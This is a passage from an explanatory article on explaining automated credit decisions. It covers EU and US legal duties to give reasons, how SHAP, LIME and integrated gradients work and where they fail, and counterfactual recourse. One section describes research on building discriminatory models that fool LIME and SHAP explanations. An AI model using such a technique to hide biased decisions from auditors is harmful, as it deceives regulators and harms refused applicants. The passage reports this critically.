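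However, someone has to suspect a problem first. CK had good reason to, because a very good score does not fit with a refusal. If the agency had sent her a bad score with the wrong reasons, she would probably have believed it. Even with this obvious contradiction, she waited more than five years after the first court ruling in her favour to learn what explanation the agency owed her.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

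Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a bank employee looks at a score and then refuses the loan, the bank may argue that the article doesn't apply. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, contains a right to an explanation that can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act sets out this right, according to the current text published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It applies when an organization bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer, the organization that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role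 in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

The Act lists high-risk uses in an annex, and Article 86 covers all of them except critical infrastructure, the annex's second point. Leaseurope (2026), which represents the leasing industry, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The Article 86 right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so someone in CK's position would normally still rely on the GDPR.

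The question about the AI system's role is useful because it lets a refused applicant find out whether the employee simply followed the score or had other reasons. But the "main elements of the decision" could turn out to mean less than the "procedure and principles actually applied". A bank might answer that its employee refused the loan because the score was low, without explaining why it was low. The European consumer organization BEUC, which campaigned for the right, maintains in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An answer that gives only the low score as the reason would not meet that standard.

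A bank can explain a system it bought only if it understands the system's output. Article 13 addresses this by requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. *Die KI-VO im Omnibus* (Schoebel, 2026), an overview of the Act, places Article 13 among the duties of providers, the companies that develop or sell the systems, and Article 86 among those of deployers. Applicants also need to know that an AI system was involved. Stanciu (2025) points to Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or supports decisions about them.

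In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July and took effect three days later. It delays three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems because, according to the EU, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring, the start date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

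| Provision | Who must do what | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider makes the system's output possible to interpret | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11) | The deployer tells people that a high-risk system is involved | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | The deployer explains the decision on request | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but open to dispute |

Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment neither changes nor mentions it. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. Read on its own, Article 86 therefore already applies.

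This is uncertain because Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no credit scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so it owes no explanation under Article 86 before then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the annex, which lists credit scoring.

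The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date on. (Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Taken literally, this could exempt a bank from Article 86 for as long as it keeps its old scoring system. However, the amendment's preamble presents this grace period mainly as a way to give providers enough time and avoid new certification, and a bank can explain a decision without redesigning or recertifying its system.

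The amendment doesn't settle the point, so the courts may have to. Before it passed, the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center (2025) wrote a manual for the Austrian social affairs ministry on how businesses should respond to Article 86 requests. But even if the right applies now, it will be hard to use before December 2027, because until then deployers don't have to tell people that a high-risk system was involved and providers don't have to make its output interpretable. For now, a refused borrower can rely more safely on the GDPR and the judgment in CK's case.

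### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice that either states its specific reasons or tells the applicant how to ask for them. Unlike the European rights, this duty covers only credit, but it applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

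Under the detailed rules in Regulation B, the lender must give its principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. CK's agency would have struggled with this rule, since "equal weighting" doesn't identify any factor as a principal reason. Yet the American duty is also modest, because under the regulation's official commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

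Such a notice is short, but whether it is true depends on how the lender picked the reasons. When inputs interact, there may be several defensible ways to rank those reasons. The notice also gives applicants less to act on than the CJEU's suggestion would. Someone who reads "length of residence" doesn't learn whether one more year, or any number of years, would have been enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, once told lenders how the duty applied to complex algorithms. Its 2022 circular said a lender could not excuse a failure to comply by claiming that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The CJEU later took the same position. A second circular, issued in 2023, warned lenders not to tick a reason on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms unless it was specific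 and accurately described why they had refused the application.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), so neither still stands as guidance. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) (2025) counted 67 documents withdrawn that day, including these two. The bureau explained that it would now issue guidance only when this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it might reissue some documents. In December 2025 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the withdrawal as a final rule in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025).

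The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, because guidance of this kind isn't binding, so lenders must still give specific reasons. According to the notice, much of the bureau's past guidance went further than the law allowed, but it doesn't single out either credit circular. The argument in the 2022 circular also never depended on the bureau's authority. A lender that must give an applicant specific reasons must still do so if it has chosen a model it can't understand. NCLC advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

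The duty still applies, but the bureau is now less likely to act against a lender that sends a vague notice. It said it would not prioritize action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance, though it pointed out that other federal regulators and the states have overlapping powers. In the EU, the rule that complexity is no excuse comes from the highest court, so a regulator cannot remove it by changing its policy.

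An American lender with a complex model must therefore still choose a few inputs to name as its principal reasons. One common way to choose them is to use a feature attribution method such as SHAP.

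## Dividing a loan decision among its inputs with SHAP

SHAP divides any model's result into shares, one for each input, that add up exactly. This is convenient for lenders, who need reasons to put in a letter. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals and found that SHAP is widely used for credit risk. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) also describes SHAP and LIME as common tools among lenders.

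SHAP is based on a method Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the inputs as the players and the gap between the prediction and a baseline as the winnings.

### Averaging over every order

Under the bank's second rule, savings reduce the penalty for a missed payment. Our applicant, with four years in her job, savings of 3,000 and one missed payment, scores 12. The reference applicant, with six years, savings of 4,000 and no missed payments, scores 24. SHAP divides this gap of −12 among the three inputs.

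SHAP starts with the reference applicant and swaps in our applicant's details. The value of a subset of inputs is the score when those inputs come from our applicant and the rest come from the reference applicant. Swapping in only her savings gives 21, which is 3 points below the reference applicant's score. Swapping in only her missed payment gives 20, because the reference applicant's savings of 4,000 reduce the penalty to 4. Swapping in both gives 16.

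The effect of a swap therefore depends on the swaps before it. The missed payment subtracts 5 points if her smaller savings are already in place, and 4 if they aren't. SHAP averages each swap's effect over every possible order.

| Order of the swaps | Years in job | Savings | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, savings, missed payment | −4 | −3 | −5 |
| Years, missed payment, savings | −4 | −4 | −4 |
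| Savings, years, missed payment | −4 | −3 | −5 |
| Savings, missed payment, years | −4 | −3 | −5 |
| Missed payment, years, savings | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Missed payment, savings, years | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| **Average (the SHAP share)** | **−4** | **−3.5** | **−4.5** |

Each order starts at 24 and ends at 12, so every row adds up to −12, and the averages must too. Under the bank's original rule, the shares were −4, −3 and −5. Her score and the reference score are the same under both rules, but half a point has moved from the missed payment to her savings.

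Many orders share the same swaps, so the formula groups them by subset:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, M is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the value of subset S. The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For savings, the four subsets have weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so φ for savings is −3/3 − 3/6 − 4/6 − 4/3 = −3.5.

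Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the values of the subsets are fixed, only this division meets three conditions. The shares must add up, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. These are sensible rules for dividing credit, but none concerns what would happen if the applicant changed something. *Regional Explanations* (2026) also questions the averaging, arguing that there is no strong reason to count every subset, since some predict the outcome badly and only add noise.

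The choice of reference can also change the main reason for a refusal. Suppose the bank compares our applicant with its typical approved customer, who has five years in the job, savings of 6,000 and no missed payments, and scores 28. The gap is now −16, and SHAP assigns −2 to years in the job, −10.5 to savings and −3.5 to the missed payment. Both calculations are correct, but the bank's letter would now give her savings as the main reason instead of the missed payment.

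### A billion subsets

The number of subsets grows from eight with three inputs to about 1.07 billion with 30. In practice, SHAP usually compares the applicant with a sample of customers rather than just one. With 100 customers in the sample, an exact calculation could take more than 100 billion runs of the model. At a million runs per second, that would take about 30 hours for one applicant.

Most software therefore estimates the shares. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of subsets of the inputs and fits a weighted regression whose coefficients approximate the shares. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a family of such methods, some of which work only for one type of model.

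Decision trees are an exception. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes a method that tracks all the subsets at once as they pass down the branches of a tree. It explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. Many lenders could therefore avoid estimation error by using trees.

For other models, the choice of shortcut can matter a lot. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) compared two SHAP programs on the same fraud-detection network, using 200 cases. Their rankings of the inputs had a correlation of only 0.49, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Two analysts who both used SHAP could therefore give different reasons for the same model's decisions.

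### LIME and integrated gradients

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. To explain a prediction, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to her. If the copies stay close to our applicant, the formula will add about 2 points for each extra year and about 4 for each extra thousand in savings, and subtract about 5 for each missed payment. These numbers are slopes, so they don't have to add up to the gap of −12. If the copies range more widely, the slopes can change.

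Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant, measures how steeply the output responds to each input along the way, and adds up the results:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here x is the applicant, b is the baseline, f is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. Using the original reference applicant, the shares are −4, −3.5 and −4.5, exactly as with SHAP. The two methods don't always agree, but both produce shares that add up to the gap. (On the way, integrated gradients has to score someone with half a missed payment.)

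### Equal shares from opposite rules

Suppose two banks consider only whether an applicant has a steady income and whether she has a guarantor. The strict bank requires both, while the lenient bank requires at least one. Both banks refuse the baseline applicant, who has neither, and approve our new applicant, who has both.

| | Strict bank | Lenient bank |
|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | Refused | Refused |
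| Steady income only | Refused | Approved |
| Guarantor only | Refused | Approved |
| Both signals | Approved | Approved |
| SHAP share of each signal | ½ | ½ |
| If her guarantor withdraws | She loses the loan | Nothing changes |

An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. At the strict bank, the first signal adds 0 and the second adds 1. At the lenient bank, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. SHAP averages over the two possible orders, so each signal gets ½ at both banks. An applicant who sees these shares can't tell whether she would be refused if she lost her guarantor.

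People may like the equal split anyway. Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed 34 people a small model that predicted a high risk of disease only for patients with both a fever and a cough. The average risk was 20 and a patient with both symptoms had a risk of 80, which left 60 points to divide between the symptoms. The most popular split was 30 points each, as in SHAP. But without the cough, the patient's predicted risk would fall by about 80 points.

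They also partly solve this problem by calculating separate shares for interactions. At the strict bank, each signal then gets 0 by itself and the pair gets 1. At the lenient bank, each signal gets 1 and the pair gets −1, since having both is no better than having one. These numbers distinguish the two banks, but a model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs, and interactions among three or more inputs are still hidden in the totals.

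Another solution is to give shares to groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies neural networks that calculate their output as a sum of contributions. It proves that when inputs act jointly, a single contribution per input cannot match the effect of adding every possible subset. In its calculations, the total error grew exponentially with the number of inputs, but with the right groups it could be zero. For the strict bank, a single group containing both signals, with a share of 1, describes the decision perfectly.

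SHAP can also give no credit to an input that decides the result. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which one input is enough to guarantee the prediction but gets zero credit, while inputs that play no part in that guarantee get some.

### When the shares are no better than a coin flip

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem goes well beyond such small examples. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

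- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate curves, one per input, then each input's share depends only on its own curve.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does the version of SHAP in most software.

The theorem also assumes that the model is flexible enough that its output could follow any pattern the analyst is asking about near the applicant, and connected straight-line segments further away. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this. The baseline must include some values outside the range the analyst is asking about, as it nearly always does.

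Suppose an analyst sees only the shares and wants to know whether slightly larger savings would raise or lower an applicant's score. Let p be her chance of being right when the true answer is "raise", and q her chance when it is "lower", each for the model that suits her worst. The theorem says that

p + q ≤ 1

for any way of using the shares. Someone who flips a coin gets ½ + ½ = 1, and someone who always answers "raise" gets 1 + 0 = 1. Without knowing more about the model, the analyst can't be sure of doing better than either of them.

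The proof relies on the fact that a share depends on what the model does far from the applicant. Suppose two banks score people on savings alone. At both, a customer with 3,000 scores 12 and the reference customer, who has 10,000, scores 24. Completeness means savings must get a share of −12 at both banks. But the score rises steadily with savings at the first bank, while at the second it dips between 2,000 and 4,000 before it climbs, so saving another 500 would raise the customer's score at the first bank and lower it at the second.

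Conversely, if one of these banks cut the score for savings of 10,000 from 24 to 7, the share would change from −12 to +5, even though nothing had changed for anyone with about 3,000. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build such pairs for any share and any two patterns the analyst wants to tell apart.

Each model in their proof is a sum of curves with no interactions, like the pneumonia model. Anyone who saw the curve for savings would know the answer at once. The model contains the information, but it is lost when the curve is reduced to a single number.

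The theorem is about the worst case, and a share will often have the right sign. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages. For simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a chosen at random and under certain conditions on the baseline, the share has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply if the analyst knows that the model is linear. Under the bank's original rule, savings had a share of −3 because the applicant had 1,000 less than the reference applicant, so each thousand must be worth 3 points. Methods that report the model's slope at the applicant's exact position are also reliable for extremely small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients can still be wrong about these changes because they depend on the distant baseline.

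The theorem does not cover decision trees either, because their output changes in steps rather than along sloping lines. But trees can have the same problem, since the strict and lenient banks both use rules that would fit in a small tree. Bilodeau and colleagues also do not prove the result for the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations, though they expect a similar one to hold.

SHAP might be more reliable on real networks than the theorem implies, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested it on some. They trained 10 neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five made up of tables (including one of credit applications) and three of images, and picked 20 cases per network. For each case, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the network's output changed. They used the shares to guess whether raising the input would raise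 the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, simpler methods such as LIME and the plain slope sometimes did much better, probably because both questions were about small changes. On images, no method did much better than chance. These results are harder to dismiss than the theorem because nobody had designed the networks to make these methods fail.

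Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To check whether a model is sensitive to an input, an analyst can try random values within the range of interest and see whether the output ever changes by more than some threshold. This never raises a false alarm. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, the chance of detecting a real sensitivity after n tries is at least

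1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the threshold, L is the maximum rate of change and δ is the size of the range. With a threshold of 1%, a range of 5% and a maximum rate of 1, five tries are enough for a 92% chance. The number grows exponentially when several inputs vary together. For 10 inputs, a chance of over 90% takes about 20,000 runs. A computer can usually do that quickly for a credit model, but trying out all the combinations of 30 inputs would be hopeless.

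### Inputs that move together

To calculate a share, SHAP mixes the applicant's details with those of other people. This can produce impossible customers, such as someone with a loan of 200,000 and a monthly repayment of 20. The model's training data included no one like this, so its output may be meaningless, but SHAP still uses it to calculate the shares.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three ways to fill in the inputs left out of a subset. An analyst can take their values from one reference case, from a population regardless of the applicant's other details, or only from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs in the subset. The third way avoids impossible combinations of inputs, but it can give credit to an input that the model never uses, as happened with BMI in the example from Chen and colleagues.

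In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, tested how much correlation matters in practice. They used two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, so the true importance of every input was known. The inputs were independent in one dataset and mildly correlated in the other, with a typical correlation of about 0.2, which is common in credit data.

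They trained four kinds of model on each dataset and applied four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. Across 500 repetitions with independent inputs, the methods ranked the inputs almost perfectly. With correlated inputs, the median agreement with the true ranking usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. Inputs among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

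These results are striking for such a simple rule, but they don't show that the methods misdescribed the models. Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the rule that produced the data, not with what each model had learned. A random forest may rely on an input that merely correlates with an important one, and a faithful explanation should then rank that input highly. Either way, a lender who reads the ranking as a list of what drives repayment would be misled.

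Cickovic and Serafino, who write in a personal capacity, suggest reporting shares for groups of related inputs and testing how the output changes when the inputs do. They consider the versions of SHAP that handle correlated inputs impractical for routine use, because one requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together and another requires a map of what causes what.

### Methods that disagree

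Data scientists often use several methods to explain the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan denial for which one explanation counted a bankruptcy towards the denial and another counted it against the denial.

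Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including SHAP and LIME, on several datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each. They also disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression, which suggests that the disagreement may get worse as models become more complex. However, SHAP and LIME largely agreed when they explained an image classifier in terms of whole patches of an image, where their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

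LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. For our original applicant, LIME gives savings a positive number because more savings would raise her score. SHAP gives savings a negative number because she has less than the reference applicant. Both are right because they measure different things, but someone who sees only two bar charts may not realize this. In 86% of responses to an online study by Krishna and colleagues, people either settled disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

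### Hiding discrimination from an explanation

A lender could also design a discriminatory model to fool the explanation method. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that deliberately discriminated but looked harmless when explained with these methods. One used the German loan data and was designed to judge applicants by gender alone. In 91% of test cases, LIME ranked the size of the loan payments relative to income as the most important input. A version designed to fool SHAP moved gender out of first place in 85% of cases, but it matched the openly discriminatory model's decisions only 80% of the time.

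Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). But a regulator can detect a model that judges people by gender without any explanation method, because the model will approve men and women at very different rates. A lender's explanation of its own model is weak evidence that the model is fair.

### What SHAP is good for

Completeness, the property that SHAP's shares add up exactly, is one of the two properties behind the impossibility theorem, so an exact sum doesn't show that the shares will answer questions about what would change the result. Some people in finance see the exact sum as SHAP's great strength. *SHARC* (2026), which applies SHAP to the capital that banks must hold against risk, argues that shares with nothing left over fit what regulators expect of a bank's models. An auditor who wants to account for every point of a score may also find this useful.

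The best argument for SHAP is that it helps with debugging. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used it to monitor a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, based on 147,000 procedures and 2,185 inputs. They divided the model's errors, rather than its predictions, among the inputs to see which ones were making it less accurate over time. As a test, they swapped the labels of two rooms partway through the data, and they could see the mistake in the shares. They also used the shares to find a real fault in the data that nobody had noticed.

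Here SHAP only had to show people where to look. They could then check the hospital's records, and a false lead would have wasted little of their time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of testing a model. It also proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often, though methods can agree and still be wrong.

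Practitioners seem to use these tools mostly for such purposes. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 70.6% of the 34 respondents had used feature attribution. Debugging was a goal for 52.9% and regulatory compliance for only 8.8%. About three quarters said that explanation methods had helped them at least moderately. The sample is small and respondents were judging their own projects, but it seems unlikely that the methods were useless to so many of them.

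*Position: Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares six regulatory frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, and concludes that current methods cannot meet them for financial systems built on language models. One reason it gives is the amount of computation SHAP needs when every word or part of a word is an input. A letter with 300 such inputs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets of inputs. The paper also reports that LIME's rankings can vary considerably between runs on the same input.

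The amount of computation SHAP needs is a weaker objection than it looks, because approximations exist and a lender that uses tree models can calculate the shares exactly. But an applicant still can't learn from an exact share what would have changed the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends SHAP both to auditors who examine a whole model and to people who rule on individual complaints, while warning that it shows correlation rather than cause. The recommendation to auditors is easier to defend, because they can follow up a surprising pattern with other tests, while someone ruling on a complaint may have only the shares.

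A lender could treat SHAP as a source of leads too, and check each one by rerunning the model before putting it in a letter. For our applicant, the reruns would show that more savings could get her the loan, even though SHAP ranks savings last.

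## Telling a refused applicant what to change

When a bank reruns its model to find out what would have got an applicant the loan, it is looking for a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that companies offer one for every automated decision about a person, favourable or not. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused him because he earns £30,000, and that it would have lent to him if he had earned £45,000.

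They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. This short statement seems to help with all three. If the applicant actually earns £45,000, the bank has the wrong data and he can contest the refusal. If he is expecting a raise, he knows when to reapply. The bank doesn't have to reveal its formula, and the letter is as short for a neural network as for a rule with three inputs.

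In 2017 Wachter and colleagues believed that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The CJEU has since found that it does. In CK's case, the court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed.

### The nearest applicant who gets the loan

Many different changes would reverse most refusals, so the bank needs a way to choose one. Wachter and colleagues borrow the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophy. Let x be the applicant's inputs and c(x) the decision. The counterfactual is the x′ that solves

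minimize d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x)

where d measures how far apart two applicants are. They suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the typical distance between a customer's value and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when customers differ a lot on that input. Adding up absolute differences also favours answers that change only one or two inputs, which keeps the letter short.

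To find x′, a computer starts from random values and adjusts them to minimize λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model's score and y′ is the score the applicant needs. It raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. Different starting values can lead to different answers, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several. But the search doesn't guarantee that any of them is the nearest.

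The answer also depends on how the bank measures distance. Researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the student needed an impossible grade average of 8.4 and a slightly better exam score to reach an average prediction. With the weighted distance above, the answer for the same network was an exam score of 34.9 and no change in grades.

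Two of the five students in this example were Black, and for both the change included being white. This is good evidence that the network used race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't good evidence that the network ignored race, because there may be more than one way to change the result.

### What the applicant takes for granted

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine an applicant who acts on such a letter. She is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she increase her balance to $14,000. She works out that if she raises her income to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

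The bank has run its model on a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $14,000. The woman who reapplies will be two years older, earn more and perhaps have saved a little extra. Her plan works only if the model treats these two people alike, so she is assuming that:

- more savings or income than the letter asks for will never count against her
- the advice will still hold after two more birthdays

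She may also assume that the bank would give similar advice to similar people, such as a friend of about her age and income who asks her how to get a loan.

A random forest can break all of these assumptions. Suppose the bank uses a forest of three trees and lends when at least two of them approve the applicant. Tree A approves people with a balance of at least $12,000. Tree B approves people under 33 with a balance between $14,000 and $15,000. Tree C approves people who earn at least $80,000.

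| Who applies | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant today, with $4,000 | No | No | No | Refused |
| The same applicant with $14,000 | Yes | Yes | No | Approved |
| The same applicant with $16,000 | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| The applicant at 34, with $14,000 and an income of $55,000 | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Her 33-year-old friend, who also saves up $14,000 | Yes | No | No | Refused |

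The letter was true, and $14,000 was the smallest balance that would have got her the loan. A computer could learn Tree B from a few young customers who happened to repay, though nobody would write it by hand.

Günther and colleagues show similar behaviour in a real forest of 20 decision trees, trained on US census data to predict who has a high income. In the case they plot, working more hours than the counterfactual required made the prediction unfavourable again. A single decision tree trained on the same data behaved as most people would expect. They accept that a bank may be unlikely to use such an erratic model, but an applicant can't tell from the letter whether the bank does.

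### When following the advice changes something else

A counterfactual explanation describes what happens when one input changes and all the others stay the same, but people often can't change one input alone. Under the bank's first rule, for example, the applicant with four years in her job, savings of 3,000 and one missed payment needed about 2,670 more in savings. If she takes a better-paid job to save faster, her years in the job drop to zero, she loses 8 points, and she then needs about 5,330 more. The bank's advice was right about the model, but saving another 2,670 would no longer be enough.

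Knock-on effects can also help. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, consider a bank that approves a loan when

salary + 5 × balance ≥ 225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores 200,000 points, which is 25,000 too few. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000, so the letter would list a $25,000 raise as one way to qualify. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance. Together these are worth 10,000 + 15,000 = 25,000 points, which is exactly what she needs.

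In another of their examples, a farming team wants a better rice harvest, and a counterfactual recommends a field at a higher altitude. Temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so the higher field would also be colder, and moving there could leave the predicted harvest unchanged.

Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing the recommended inputs is guaranteed to have the predicted result only if none of the model's other inputs depends on them. Inputs like salary, savings and length of employment rarely meet this condition. They suggest looking for the set of actions that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest set of inputs, and including each action's effects on other inputs. For the applicant above, a computer would first calculate that her balance is $2,500 more than 30% of her salary. It would keep this difference fixed, set her salary to $85,000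 and calculate a new balance of $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000. Then it would run the bank's model with the new salary and balance.

This solves the problem if the bank knows how all its inputs affect one another and there are no hidden causes, but few banks could claim that. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and even harder to explain to customers. They acknowledged that unexpected links between inputs could make counterfactuals less useful as a guide to future behaviour. Their case for leaving out causal models is most convincing for people who want to contest a decision, because correcting a mistake in the bank's records doesn't change anything else in the applicant's life.

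*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) adds that a recommended change may not correspond to any real action and may affect parts of a person's life unrelated to the loan. It makes the same criticism of the principal reasons that American lenders have to give.

The model may also change while the applicant is saving. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) examines how the advice itself can cause this. Suppose a bank doesn't know its customers' incomes, and its model has learned that people who own dishwashers tend to repay. If the bank tells refused applicants to buy a dishwasher, owning one will become a weaker sign of income as more people follow the advice, and the next version of the model will give it less weight. Advice is "performatively valid" if it still works under the best model the bank could train after people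 have followed it.

Wachter and colleagues mention a simple way around much of this. The bank could promise in a contract to lend to the applicant if she meets the stated terms within a set time. She would then not have to guess how the model will treat her at 34, but the bank would take the risk that she is no longer a good customer by then.

### What an explanation rules out

Without such a promise, an applicant has to draw her own conclusions about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, first published 2025, revised November 2026) works out when she can do so safely.

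Suppose she knows what kind of model the bank uses, and call the set of all models of that kind F. The bank's actual model is f, her inputs are x₀, and the explanation is E(f, x₀). Once she has the decision, or the score behind it, she can narrow F down to the models that agree with it:

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

The explanation lets her narrow this down further, to the models that would also have produced the same explanation:

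F_explain = {g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}

A model can have several valid counterfactuals, so for counterfactual explanations, F_explain contains every model for which the counterfactual in the applicant's letter is valid.

Nearly every explanation rules out something. The output of a decision tree changes in steps, so its slope at x₀ is almost always zero. A letter reporting a slope of zero rules out only the trees that have a step at exactly x₀, which is useless to the applicant. Günther and colleagues therefore set a slightly higher standard. Draw a random sample S of n customers, and write F|S for all the different lists of outputs that models in F could give them. An explanation is informative if

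Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

In other words, there must be some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation rules out at least one list of outputs. A method is informative for F if this is true for every model in F and almost every applicant, once the sample is large enough. It is fully uninformative if, for every model in F and almost every applicant, that chance is zero no matter how large the sample is.

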